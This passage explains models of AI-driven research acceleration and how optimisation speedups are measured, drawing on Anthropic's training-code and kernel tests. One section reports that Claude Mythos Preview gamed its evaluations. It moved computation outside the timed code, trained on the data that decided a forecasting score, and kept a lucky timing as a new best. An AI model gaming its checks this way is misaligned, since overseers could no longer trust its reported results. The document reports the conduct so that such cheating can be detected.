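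Some of these figures also measure the wrong kind of efficiency. The equation with AI labour assumes that running an AI researcher takes less computation over time. The computer vision figure measures the computation needed to train a system, and the reinforcement learning figure measures how much experience a system needs to learn. Gains of these kinds don't necessarily allow more copies of an AI researcher to run on the same chips.

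Research effort is even harder to measure. For a chess program, it could mean the work of the program's own developers or that of everyone who studies game-playing software. The narrower group often grows much faster while a field is new. If it doubles every year and the wider group doubles every three years, the shortcut gives returns three times as high when effort is measured by the wider group. A count of authors also leaves out the growing computing power they use for experiments and counts a newcomer the same as an experienced researcher.

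Researchers may also move into a field because it is already making rapid progress, in which case a statistical link between effort and progress doesn't show how much progress extra effort would bring. Erdil and colleagues looked for a way to correct for this in the chess data but did not find one.

### From past software to automated AI research

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, applies these estimates to AI systems that could take over all research on AI software. They explain the threshold with a toy model. One AI researcher writes a paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AI researchers. If each doubling needs three times as many papers as the last, the first three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months. If each needs only one and a half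 times as many, they take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but in the second the number of researchers grows faster than the number of papers needed.

Eth and Davidson considered computer vision the most relevant of Epoch's five fields, and the central estimate of returns there was 1.4. They also made a rough estimate for algorithms of all kinds. On large problems, the typical family of algorithms had become 28 per cent more efficient each year, while US programming employment and the number of computer science degrees had grown by about 7 per cent a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives returns of about 4, but they advised treating this figure with particular caution.

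They then made three adjustments:

1. Some software improvements multiply the gains from better training algorithms. For example, engineers can give a finished model better tools or make it produce text faster. This might raise the returns by up to a factor of two.
2. Efficiency figures don't fully capture new capabilities, which might raise the returns by another factor of two. With both adjustments, their best guess was about 1 to 4.
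3. The historical gains came while computing power was growing, which allowed larger experiments and opened up easy discoveries at each new scale. With computing power held constant, they lowered the range to about 0.5 to 2.

These factors are judgements about effects that nobody has measured well, and the final range extends from half the threshold to twice it. One of Eth and Davidson's examples assumes that the first doubling after full automation takes a month. On that assumption, and ignoring stepping on toes, returns of 0.5 make each doubling take twice as long as the last, and software becomes about 13 times as efficient in the first year. With returns of 2, each doubling takes 0.71 times as long as the last, and efficiency in the model becomes infinite in less than four months.

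Forethought concluded that software progress alone was "at least decently likely" to accelerate if computing power stayed constant and people did not prevent it, but that nobody could be confident either way. It expected the time needed to train new systems to delay the acceleration, not prevent it. With returns of 0.7, progress would gradually slow, but software could still improve about thirtyfold in ten months.

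The returns must eventually fall, because a fixed set of chips can't support unlimited capability. Eth and Davidson saw no good reason why that limit should lie just above human ability. They argued that humans are the first species intelligent enough to do science, and probably not the most intelligent possible. They also expected that training the first fully automated researchers would take far more computation than a human brain uses while growing up, which would leave much room for improvement. This is a reason to think an acceleration could continue for a while once it started, but it doesn't show that the returns will be above 1 at the start.

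Epoch AI was more cautious about an acceleration from software alone. Its estimates were compatible with one, but it did not consider them strong evidence. It noted that hardware and software had historically improved at similar rates, which could be because better hardware let researchers test more complex ideas.

Cunningham and colleagues give a more recent figure for language models, using the shortcut of dividing growth rates. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort each grow threefold a year, which gives returns of exactly 1. They call the inputs highly uncertain, and the result changes greatly with the choice of efficiency estimate. One study they cite puts progress in pretraining, the main phase of training, at 2.5x a year for the largest models, which would give returns of about 0.8. Another puts progress from all sources at 10x a year, which would give about 2.1.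 The shortcut itself can also be wrong by a factor of three, as the chess data showed.

### Loops that run through several sectors

Assuming fixed computing power simplifies the mathematics, but AI companies keep buying chips, and AI may help design better ones. Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek extended Jones's approach to several connected fields of research in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (April 2026), a working paper of the US National Bureau of Economic Research. Their framework also includes the loop in which AI increases economic output, some of which pays for more AI.

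An example with two sectors shows how such connections change the threshold. Suppose that one per cent more software knowledge speeds up progress in software by 0.8 per cent and in chip design by 0.3 per cent, while one per cent more chip knowledge speeds up progress in chip design by 0.8 per cent and in software by 0.3 per cent. Neither field would accelerate alone, because 0.8 is below one. But if both kinds of knowledge rise by one per cent, progress in each field speeds up by 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1 per cent, which is above one per cent, so both accelerate. If each field's effect on the other were only 0.1 per cent, the total would be 0.9 per cent and growth would slow.

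Real sectors affect each other less evenly, so adding up the effects on one of them isn't enough. The general method arranges all the elasticities in a square table, or matrix, whose dominant eigenvalue measures the combined strength of all the loops. As Cunningham and colleagues explain, the paper proves that acceleration sustains itself when this number exceeds one. In the two examples it is 1.1 and 0.9.

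Cunningham and colleagues derive a condition for AI progress to accelerate, based on three feedback loops. In the first, the research loop, better AI finds better algorithms. In the second, better AI earns money that pays for more training computation and data, which improve AI without any new algorithm. In the third, the money pays for computing power that researchers use to run experiments and AI assistants. Under the paper's simplifying assumptions, progress accelerates if the strengths of the three loops add up to more than one. A research loop with a strength of 0.7 would fade on its own, but progress could accelerate if the other two loops contributed 0.2 each.

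Returns to software research below 1 therefore don't rule out acceleration in AI as a whole. According to Epoch AI, acceleration through software alone requires much stronger conditions than acceleration through software and hardware together. But the wider loops are slower, because companies have to earn or raise the money and then build chip factories and data centres. Their strength is also largely unknown. Including them adds five elasticities to the condition for acceleration, and Cunningham and colleagues found little direct evidence for one of these, the effect of AI capabilities on economic output. In a survey they cite of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. AI companies' own budgets have grown much faster, but so far the money has come mostly from investors rather than revenue, so that part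 of the loop depends on what investors expect AI to earn.

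## How the length of each turn limits acceleration

When an AI system finds a better way to train models, the company has to train a new model, test it and put it to work before the discovery can help make the next one. Capability therefore rises in steps, and the time each step takes limits how sharply progress can accelerate. Jones's equation leaves out this delay because it treats progress as continuous, with every small gain in efficiency immediately helping with the next.

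### Turns of seconds, months and decades

Toby Ord, of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, calls the length of one full turn of the feedback loop the generation time. It runs from one improvement to the next one made with its help. The term comes from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives very different durations for the loops through which AI can feed back into its own development. An agent can redesign its scaffold, the program that surrounds its language model, in seconds. Improving pretraining takes months. Designing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest circuits on today's chips, would take decades.

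A continuous equation can approximate feedback that grows in steps if the steps are short. When a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker from 30 metres away, for example, the howl gets louder in steps of about a tenth of a second, and a continuous equation describes it well enough. The approximation is much worse for AI models that take months to train.

The fastest loops also have the least to improve. Ord expects an agent that only redesigns its scaffold to soon run out of useful changes, like the self-modifying coding agents described earlier. Further progress would then have to come from one of the slower loops.

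### When growth can reach infinity

Suppose that capability, *A*, starts at 2 and improves at a rate of *A*² a year. If it improved continuously, *A* would reach infinity after six months. Suppose instead that improvements arrive once a year, each adding *A*² to *A*. Capability then goes from 2 to 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million after four years. This growth is faster than any exponential, but *A* is finite on every date, because each turn adds a finite amount and only finitely many turns have taken place. Larger improvements wouldn't change that, and shorter turns wouldn't either if they had a minimum length, such as a week.

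For growth to reach infinity by some date, which mathematicians call a singularity, infinitely many turns have to fit in before that date. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described such a case in 1985. Computing speed doubles every two years, and AI systems take over the research that makes this happen. After the first doubling they think twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third half a year, and so on:

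2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ... = 4 years.

From the second turn on, the time left until the four-year mark equals the length of the turn just finished. The total never passes four years, so infinitely many doublings fit into that time.

Even if each turn is shorter than the last, only a finite number may finish by any given date. Suppose the turns take 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The third and fourth turns together take more than half a year. So do the next four, and the next eight, so the total time eventually passes any limit. The total grows slowly, since ten turns take 2.9 years and a million take only 14.4.

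Ord proves that growth made up of such steps has a singularity exactly when it meets two conditions:

- The generation times add up to a finite total. He calls this the Zeno condition, a reference to the Greek philosopher's paradoxes about infinitely many steps.
- Capability rises without bound as the number of turns increases. Gains that halve each time would fail this condition.

If the first condition fails, only finitely many turns finish before any given date. If the second fails, capability stays below some limit even after infinitely many turns. If both hold, capability passes every finite level within the finite total time the turns take.

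A process that easily meets one condition still has no singularity if it fails the other. In one of Ord's examples, the *n*th turn takes 1/*n* years and multiplies capability, *A*, by 2^*A*. Starting from *A* = 1, capability has more than 600 digits after four turns, or about two years, but there is no singularity. In another example, the *n*th turn takes 1/*n*^1.01 years and only adds 1/*n* to capability. This process reaches a singularity after about a century, but for the first few decades its capability grows vastly more slowly than in the first example.

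The roboticist Hans Moravec found the same dividing line in a model of computer speed. If machines of the *n*th generation are *n* times as fast as the first, successive generations take 1, 1/2, 1/3 years and so on. That total grows without limit, so there is no singularity. If they are *n*² times as fast, the generations take 1, 1/4, 1/9 years and so on, which add up to about 1.64 years.

Neither model is realistic. Sustaining Moore's law took ever more researchers and capital, and new chips take time to manufacture no matter how fast their designers think. In Forethought's report, Eth and Davidson considered a similar loop in which each AI system shortens the training of the next. Even a small saving would produce a singularity if it could be repeated forever. If every training run took 1 per cent less time than the last, roughly the saving AlphaEvolve made once, infinitely many runs would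 fit into 100 times the length of the first, or 25 years if the first run took three months. But Eth and Davidson did not claim that such savings could continue indefinitely, and Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero.

### Generation time and doubling time

The generation time is easy to confuse with the doubling time, which also depends on how much each turn achieves. A loop that doubles capability in each one-second turn and a loop that quadruples it in each two-second turn both have a doubling time of one second, although the quadrupling loop's generation time is twice as long.

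The difference matters because the doubling time can shrink towards zero while the generation time stays the same. The table compares two loops. In one, each turn takes a year but achieves more than the last. In the other, each turn doubles capability but takes half as long as the last.

| Turn | Doubling time in both loops | Yearly turns | Shrinking turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | 2x in 12 months | 2x in 12 months |
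| 2 | 6 months | 4x in 12 months | 2x in 6 months |
| 3 | 3 months | 16x in 12 months | 2x in 3 months |
| 4 | 1.5 months | 256x in 12 months | 2x in 1.5 months |
| All four | | 32,768x in 48 months | 16x in 22.5 months |

The two loops have identical doubling times, but only the one with shrinking turns reaches infinity, after 24 months. In the loop with yearly turns, the doubling time is only an average. All eight doublings of the fourth turn arrive together at the end of the year, so none can help produce the others.

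### From human speed to machine speed

If generation times have a minimum, growth after they reach it depends on how much each turn adds. A fixed amount per turn gives linear growth, and a fixed percentage gives exponential growth. Ord finds the second case quite plausible and describes four phases that would follow. In the illustration here, each turn raises capability by 20 per cent and the generation time falls from six months to one month.

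1. People do the research. Two turns a year raise capability by 44 per cent, and growth is exponential.
2. AI does more and more of the work, so the turns get shorter and the growth rate climbs. When a turn takes three months, capability roughly doubles every year. The climb slows towards the end of this phase, as the generation time nears its minimum.
3. AI does all the research, and a turn takes one month. Capability grows almost ninefold a year, but the growth rate has stopped rising.
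4. Further improvements run out, and capability levels off.

Progress accelerates only in the second phase. The third phase is much faster than the first but just as steady. Capability could also level off well below the highest intelligence possible in principle, which some discussions treat as the only limit. Ord lists several nearer limits, including the best possible silicon chip, the best possible neural network, and training data that lack information about some subjects.

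A fixed delay also limits growth in a model by the mathematician Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*. Burtsev compares the strength of the feedback with how quickly further progress gets harder. The ratio, *R*, has a threshold of 1, like the loop gain. The delay, τ (tau), is the time before an improvement comes back as greater research capability. It has no effect on the threshold, so even a slow loop can amplify its own gains. But it does limit how fast they grow. However much research effort a company adds, the growth rate of the extra gain can't exceed

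ln(*R*)/τ.

The gain can be multiplied by at most *R* during each delay. If *R* is 1.1 and the delay is six months, the gain takes at least 3.6 years to double. Halving the delay halves this minimum, but hiring more researchers can't reduce it. Burtsev concludes that a company could pass the threshold well before anyone could tell the result from ordinary progress.

Change can still be very rapid with a fixed delay if the feedback is strong. In Burtsev's most extreme scenario, the delay is half a year, yet AI moves between the levels he labels artificial general intelligence and superintelligence in 0.45 years, compared with 72 years without feedback. He chose these levels and the strength of the feedback to illustrate the model, since nobody has measured the quantities it depends on.

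Progress could become much faster without any lasting acceleration. Ord points out that if AI simply made research ten times as fast, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress at the old pace. If algorithmic efficiency had been tripling every year, it would then grow about 59,000-fold a year. The growth rate would jump once and then stay constant, but he thinks even that could be dangerous.

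### Why a short record can't settle the question

Whether a singularity occurs depends on the whole future course of the process, so measurements over a limited period can't confirm one or rule it out. Suppose researchers find an elasticity of 1.14, meaning that 1 per cent more capability makes improvement 1.14 per cent faster. In Jones's equation, the elasticity would stay at 1.14 and produce a singularity. In the *A* log *A* equation, Ord's example of growth without a singularity, the elasticity is also about 1.14 when *A* is 1,000, but it falls to 1.07 when *A* is a million and keeps approaching 1. One measurement can't distinguish between the two equations. An elasticity below 1 doesn't rule out a singularity either, because it could rise later.

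Ord suggests that the second equation could apply if each AI researcher benefits slightly from the work of all the others, since each one's contribution might then grow with the logarithm of the number of researchers. The futurist Ray Kurzweil preferred this equation because it avoids infinite growth, even though he is closely associated with the idea of a technological singularity.

A steadily rising growth rate does not imply a singularity. If capability grows by 10 per cent in the first month, 20 per cent in the second, 30 per cent in the third and so on, it increases about 310-fold in a year. But it remains finite at every date, however long the pattern continues.

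Some measures can also reach infinity without anything dramatic happening. A system's mean time between failures becomes infinite once it stops making mistakes, which only means that it is 100 per cent reliable. Ord says that METR's time horizon, which is based on the length of tasks AI can complete, is somewhat similar. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on one range of tasks, but the system might still lack creativity or the ability to learn from few examples.

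Ord still counts an elasticity above 1 as evidence for an explosion and one below 1 as evidence against it. He would also measure how the elasticity is changing, and how far and how fast generation times can fall. He suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for the later training in which models practise on tasks with checkable answers. These figures might not settle whether a singularity is possible, but they would show whether the turns were still getting shorter.

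### Research that cannot all happen at once

Running more AI researchers is one way to shorten a turn, but it works only if they can all do something useful at the same time. Phil Trammell, Epoch AI's head of economics, argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) that standard models leave out this limit. A company that doubles everything in its factory can make at least twice as many goods, but if two research teams do the same work, they produce the same idea twice, and the second copy adds almost nothing.

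Jones's equation allows for some duplication of effort through the exponent λ, but puts no upper limit on what a large enough team can achieve in a given time. With λ at 0.6, about 74 million times as many researchers could do a year's work in ten minutes. Trammell gives the example of doubling the productivity of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could do this in ten minutes, because they would have to find possible improvements, carry them out and test them, probably over several rounds. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) also notes that such models break down in the limit, where infinite labour produces infinite progress in finite time.

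AI research has two constraints of this kind. One is what Trammell calls serial depth. Some calculations in a training run need the results of earlier ones, so more chips allow more runs at once but don't necessarily make each run finish sooner. The other is coordination, because a million AI researchers have to avoid duplicating each other's plans, learn from each other's results and combine their work.

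Better tools can ease both constraints. Trammell calls such tools "parallelization technology" and gives Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate the work of several AI agents, as an example. In his model, either research effort or parallelization technology limits progress, whichever is scarcer. For example, if a company can run a million AI researchers but has work for only 10,000 at a time, doubling their efficiency lets it run two million, which adds no progress until it finds a way to use more of them at once.

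What happens after AI takes over research then depends on how fast parallelization technology improves:

- If it improves at least as fast as research effort grows, the standard result still holds.
- If it improves more slowly than research effort but faster than the technology under study, growth still explodes, but later.
- If it improves only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it climb indefinitely.

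In Trammell's model, there is still no explosion if AI algorithms have improved more slowly than research effort has grown. But faster improvement no longer implies an explosion, because the historical estimates of the returns to research come from a time when, he thinks, a shortage of researchers was usually the tighter constraint. Nobody knows whether parallelization technology could keep up with a sudden abundance of researchers.

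This matters most for forecasts of timing. In a simulation by Davidson and colleagues, whose model of connected research fields the previous section described, full automation of software research and 5 per cent automation elsewhere produce a singularity within six years. They calibrated the simulation to past trends in AI progress, which can't show how much a far larger research workforce could do in parallel. Those trends are therefore also compatible with a later singularity or, in the third case, none.

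Trammell nevertheless expects that automating research will probably produce a technological explosion. AI researchers may be much easier to coordinate than people, because new copies can start with the same knowledge and share code and experiment logs without years of training. This could greatly increase, one time, how many can work together. AI systems could also become better researchers, which would speed up progress without adding more of them.

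But identical copies tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Developers may eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than human ones, but he considers today's lack of variety a severe limitation.

Researchers have barely studied the size of the parallelization limit. Trammell proposes an experiment with NanoGPT, a small open-source program for training language models. Researchers would give increasingly large groups of AI agents the same amount of time to make the training more efficient. They could see at what group size extra agents mostly duplicate each other's work, and how far better coordination tools raise that size. Keeping the time fixed would help separate the limits of working in parallel from the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

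## How a speedup on an optimisation task is measured

An experiment like the one Trammell proposes depends on knowing how much faster the agents have made a program. Speeding up a program is an optimisation task, meaning a task with a fixed goal and a numerical score. The score here is the speedup, which is the old running time divided by the new one. A faster machine, a lucky run or a program that skips part of its work can shorten the new time without improving the code.

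Anthropic has made a long series of such measurements. It has asked one model after another to make the code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible (*When AI builds itself*). It publishes the results in system cards, the reports on capabilities and safety that accompany its models. The cards also describe several mistakes in the measurements, which show why each step of the procedure matters.

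### Fixing the conditions

Suppose an agent receives a program that trains a small language model in 100 seconds. Before the agent starts, the testers must decide what will stay the same.

Testers keep a copy of the starting program, because every speedup is relative to it, and they also need to keep the hardware the same. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that the hardware had accidentally varied between earlier runs of the training-code test. Those runs used virtual machines that could have any of several types of processor, so the measured speedup depended partly on which processor a run got. Timing the old and new programs on the same machine would not fully solve this problem, because a rewrite that divides the work among 16 processor cores, for example, gains much less on a machine with four. In June 2026 Anthropic repeated the test for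 its recent models on a single processor configuration.

The result also has to be as good as before. An agent could halve the running time by stopping training halfway, but the trained model would be worse. Anthropic therefore sets the goal and the measure of success in advance, and the rewritten code has to pass the same correctness checks as the original.

The testers then set the agent's budget, which covers its working time, computation and tools. These choices can matter as much as the model. In another Anthropic test, models speed up a kernel, the kind of routine that AlphaEvolve improved. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports that the best speedup by an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, was 190x with the standard scaffold and 427x with an experimental one. The card also describes a bug that had limited models to 200,000 tokens (pieces of text) at a time,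 even if they could handle a million.

A model may also stop with much of its budget unused, so its score depends on its persistence as well as its skill. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged a 32.64x speedup on the training code, below the 50.67x of its predecessor, Opus 4.7. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 typically stopped after one round of further optimisation and judged the result sufficient, although its strongest attempts came close to those of Opus 4.7.

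### Timing the final program

The agent now rewrites the program, times it and tries again, and it may do this hundreds of times. Even an unchanged program takes slightly longer on some runs than on others, so an agent that keeps the fastest time will tend to keep a lucky one. Suppose the timings of one program vary around 100 seconds with a standard deviation of 5 seconds. The fastest of 100 runs will typically take about 87.5 seconds, which looks like a 1.14x speedup even though the program has not changed.

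Claude Mythos Preview did this deliberately during an optimisation job inside Anthropic. After it finished improving the code, it ran about 160 more experiments, most of which repeated the same program. According to Anthropic, it described one result in its notes as "same code, lucky measurement". The program's median time was about 7.58 microseconds, but the model recorded an unusually fast run of 7.473 microseconds as a new best.

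The remedy is to choose the program first, then time it again on fresh runs and report their average or median. Anthropic's training-code test does only part of this. It divides the original training time by the fastest time the model achieved with all correctness tests passing, then averages the speedups from about 30 independent attempts. Averaging evens out luck between attempts, but each attempt's score still benefits from luck in its fastest run.

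This matters more when the speedup is small. The lucky run above was 1.4 per cent faster than the median. An error of that size would turn a true speedup of 51.3x into 52x, but it would be larger than the whole 1 per cent that AlphaEvolve saved in Gemini's training time.

### Checking that the program does the work

An agent can also reduce the measured time without making the program faster. In the training-code test, Claude Mythos Preview found that one function ran outside the timed part of the program and moved all the relevant computation there, so the timed part only looked up the finished answer. If a program took 100 seconds and 99.9 of them moved outside the timed part, the measured speedup would be 1,000x, but a user would wait as long as before.

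Checking the output would not reveal this trick, because the answer is correct. Testers have to time the whole process or inspect the code to see where the computation happens. Anthropic uses software to check the records of every attempt and flag possible cheating. Anthropic excluded invalid attempts from the final scores, and people reviewed all the highest-scoring attempts.

AI researchers call such behaviour reward hacking, and an early example was the EURISKO heuristic that credited itself with other heuristics' discoveries. Mythos Preview found a second trick in a forecasting test, where it located the data that would decide its score and trained its forecasting model on them. Anthropic had not seen either trick in these tests before, so checks that were adequate for earlier models may miss the tricks of a more capable model.

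Even when the program does all its work, the result can mislead, because the model may have seen the task, or a good solution to it, in its training data. It would then produce a fast program from memory, and the score would be weak evidence of how well it could optimise unfamiliar code. General knowledge of optimisation does not make the score misleading, since human experts have it too. Testers can reduce the risk of memorisation by using material that has never been public, as Anthropic did in a biology test with unpublished genetic sequences. For optimisation tasks, they could write new starting code for each round of testing, but scores from different rounds would then be harder to compare.

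### Comparing the result with human work

An agent's speedup is easier to interpret when we know what people can achieve on the same task. A fair comparison gives several experts the same starting program, hardware, checks and budget as the agent.

Anthropic's training-code test has a more limited human reference. According to Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the task is to optimise a program that trains a small language model on an ordinary processor (a CPU), without the specialised chips AI companies use for large models. An expert's solution made the program four times as fast, a speedup Anthropic considers equivalent to four to eight hours of human work.

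The human comparison for the training code gives only one point on the curve of what people can achieve over time. For the kernel test, Anthropic gives three points, equating a 4x speedup with one hour of human work, 200x with eight hours and 300x with 40 hours. An expert who stopped after one hour would therefore appear 50 times worse than one who worked for eight. Nobody has reported how far an expert would get on the training code in a week.

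*When AI builds itself* says that Claude has become "superhuman" at optimising steps within a clearly defined experiment. The results support this when Claude is compared with an expert who has one working day. They don't show that Claude would beat an expert who had much more time, or that it reaches a given speedup with fewer resources. Showing the latter would require measurements at several budgets.

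The same speedup can represent different amounts of work on different tasks. A 4x speedup takes an expert about an hour on the kernel and four to eight hours on the training code, so a model that scores 400x on the kernel and 50x on the training code is not necessarily eight times better at kernels.

### The results of Anthropic's training-code test

The table shows how Anthropic's models performed before and after the company fixed the processor. The last column gives how many times the running time halved in the June 2026 rerun.

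| Model, in order of release | Earlier result | Rerun on a fixed processor | Halvings in the rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.99x | 3.95x | 2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2.84x | 3.34x | 1.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.5x | 6.55x | 2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 16.53x | 16.45x | 4.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.09x | 30.75x | 4.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.33x | 35.52x | 5.2 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 42.42x | 60.81x | 5.9 |
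| Claude Opus 4.7 | 34.77x | 50.67x | 5.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | none | 32.64x | 5.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | none | 69.61x | 6.1 |

Anthropic's best-known summary of these results is that Claude's speedup rose from about 3x with Opus 4 in May 2025 to about 52x with Mythos Preview in April 2026. Mythos Preview's own system card gives the larger figure as 51.91x, but the June card lists the model's published value as 42.42x and doesn't explain the difference. The figures for Opus 4.6 differ by less, with 34x in its own card and 30.09x in the later one.

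The speedup of Mythos Preview is 42x, 52x or 61x, depending on the source. The rerun is the best of these measurements because every model had the same processor, but it makes little difference to the overall trend. The speedup rose about 17-fold from Opus 4 (3x) to Mythos Preview (52x), compared with about 15-fold in the rerun.

The choice of processor affects the comparison with people. On the fixed processor, Opus 4 already came within about 1 per cent of the human reference of 4x. But Anthropic does not report retiming the expert's solution on that processor, so the two figures may not be exactly comparable.

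In July 2026 Claude Opus 5 scored 68.54x, almost the same as Mythos 5. Anthropic did not run the test on Claude Mythos 5.1, which followed in September, because recent models had exceeded the highest human results on many tests of this kind. The company had originally used these tests to rule out the danger that a model could greatly accelerate AI research, since a model that failed them probably lacked the skills to do so. The tests can no longer rule this out once every new model passes, but a model that passes might still lack other skills that research requires.

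### What a speedup of 52x means

Suppose the original program takes 100 minutes. The expert's version takes 25 minutes, which saves 75 per cent of the time. The model's version, with a speedup of 52x, takes just under two minutes, which saves 98 per cent.

The two results look closer as percentages than as 4x and 52x. Counting how many times the running time was halved gives a clearer comparison. The expert halved it twice, from 100 minutes to 50 and then to 25. The model halved it about 5.7 times, since 2 to the power of 5.7 is about 52. By this measure, the disagreement over Mythos Preview is small, because 42x, 52x and 61x are 5.4, 5.7 and 5.9 halvings.

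Whether to measure a speedup by minutes saved or as a multiple depends on what the program is for. Someone who runs it once cares about the minutes saved. The program originally took 100 minutes, so the expert's 4x speedup saves 75 minutes and the model's 52x speedup saves another 23. Going from Mythos Preview's 60.81x to Mythos 5's 69.61x saves only about 12 seconds. Someone who wants to run as many experiments as possible cares about the multiple, because in the original 100 minutes they can run four experiments with the expert's version and 52 with the model's.

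Averages of speedups need similar care, because the ordinary average gives more weight to the best attempts. Suppose a model makes a 100-minute program 10 times as fast in one attempt and 100 times as fast in another. The ordinary average is 55x. But the two new programs take 10 minutes and 1 minute, so running both takes 11 minutes instead of 200, a speedup of about 18x.

The problem is greater when a test covers many programs. Two public tests, KernelBench and AlgoTune, handle it differently. KernelBench tests whether models can write faster kernels for common AI operations, and reports the share of tasks on which the new kernel is correct and faster than the original by more than a chosen factor. AlgoTune covers problems in mathematics and science for which good software libraries already exist. It combines the speedups with a harmonic mean, the kind of average that gives 18x in the example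 above.

The method used to summarise speedups across programs can greatly change the result. If a model speeds up one program in ten by 100x and leaves the other nine unchanged, the ordinary average is 10.9x, the harmonic mean is 1.11x, and the share of programs sped up by more than 2x is 10 per cent. A large average speedup can therefore come from a single badly written starting program.

### How the starting code affects the result

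The same final program can get different scores depending on the starting program. If the final program takes 2 seconds, it is 52 times as fast as a starting program that takes 104 seconds, but only 13 times as fast as one that an expert has already sped up to take 26 seconds. The agent may have to find most of the same improvements in both cases, because the expert's version includes only the easiest ones.

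Anthropic later introduced a harder version of the training-code test that starts from already optimised reference code. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 compares the two versions:

| Model | Original version | Harder version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 69.61x | 8.36x |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.54x | 14.19x |

Both models score far lower when they start from the better code. If that code is the expert's solution, which was four times as fast as the original program, Opus 5's result corresponds to a speedup of about 57x over the original, not far below the 68.54x it achieved when it started from the original. But Anthropic also gave the models a more neutral prompt in the harder version, so the better starting code may not account for the whole drop.

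The harder version also separates two models that looked equal on the original, possibly because the original has a ceiling. If 1 second of a 100-second program is work that no rewrite can avoid, Amdahl's law limits the speedup to 100x. A model that reaches 70x has cut the program to 1.43 seconds, leaving only 0.43 seconds of avoidable work, so a much better model would score only slightly higher. The limit for Anthropic's training code is unknown.

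Measured progress can also differ between tasks. From Opus 4.5 to Opus 5, the score on the training code rose about fourfold, from 16.45x to 68.54x. On the kernel test it rose less than twofold, from 252x to 449x. The kernel may be closer to the fastest it can run, or the models may have improved more at optimising training code than at optimising kernels. The kernel test also reports only the best speedup, so luck affects it more. For example, Opus 4.5 scored higher on it than the newer Opus 4.6 did with the standard scaffold.

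Anthropic warns that the measured speedup depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that it is not a real-world training speedup. The company thinks it is more informative to compare models with each other, or a model with a person on the same task. The harder version shows that these comparisons can also change with the starting code.

A 52x speedup on this test doesn't make AI research 52 times as fast. The test uses a small model on an ordinary processor, whereas AI companies train large models on many specialised chips, with code their engineers have already heavily optimised.

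The 52x figure also measures only how much faster the program runs. To find out how much faster the agent works than a person, testers would have to time how long each takes to reach the same speedup. Even that comparison would cover only a task for which somebody else had already chosen the goal and written the checks.

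## How far AI agents get before further gains cost too much

In a July 2026 study of agents that speed up the training of a language model, METR considers an AI agent that speeds up a program more on a $1,000 budget than a human expert does. It asks whether running the agent twice would double the gain. The second run may add less than the first, because some improvements may be beyond the agent and the first run may have used up most of the rest. The gain would double if the agent could find every possible improvement.

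### The apple-picking model

In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare an AI agent to a robot that picks apples. The robot is cheap and fast but reaches only the lower branches, while a person is slower but can reach the whole tree. Each apple is a possible improvement to a program. A "low" apple is one the agent can find, whether or not it is easy for people.

If the agent can reach a share *q* of the apples, the share still on the tree is

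q·e^(−h−a) + (1 − q)·e^(−h).

Here *h* and *a* measure how much the person and the agent have searched, calculated as the money spent on each multiplied by how fast each finds apples. Both search the lower branches, so both *h* and *a* reduce the first term, but only *h* can reduce the second.

For example, a program might have 100 possible improvements, of which the agent can find 10. Each $1,000 spent on the agent finds half of those 10 that are still left, while each $1,000 spent on a person finds 2 per cent of all the improvements still left.

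| Budget | Found by the agent alone | Found by the person alone |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| $2,000 | 7.5 | 4.0 |
| $5,000 | 9.7 | 9.6 |
| $10,000 | 10.0 | 18.3 |

The agent's first $1,000 buys five improvements, and its second buys only two and a half. The owner should switch to the person after about $2,000, because the next $1,000 would pay for 1.25 improvements from the agent or 1.85 from the person. The person then continues at the usual rate, finding 2 per cent of the remaining improvements for each $1,000. The agent's early improvements don't make this later work any faster.

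In many other models of AI research, better AI speeds up progress permanently. Cunningham and Shetty instead expect a jump with each new generation of AI models, followed by a stall until a stronger one arrives. Their account makes three predictions that evidence could refute:

- Agents beat people on small budgets and lose on large ones. An agent whose gains per dollar never fell below a person's would refute this.
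- Agents gain less from a program that other agents have already improved than from one that only people have improved. The prediction fails if a second run of the same agent regularly adds as much as the first.
- A new AI model causes a single jump. If one unchanged model kept finding improvements at its initial rate, there would be no stall to explain.

The third prediction is hard to test using progress across the whole field, because new models arrive every few months, people use AI in their own work, and a human discovery can bring further improvements within an agent's reach. All three would smooth out the jumps.

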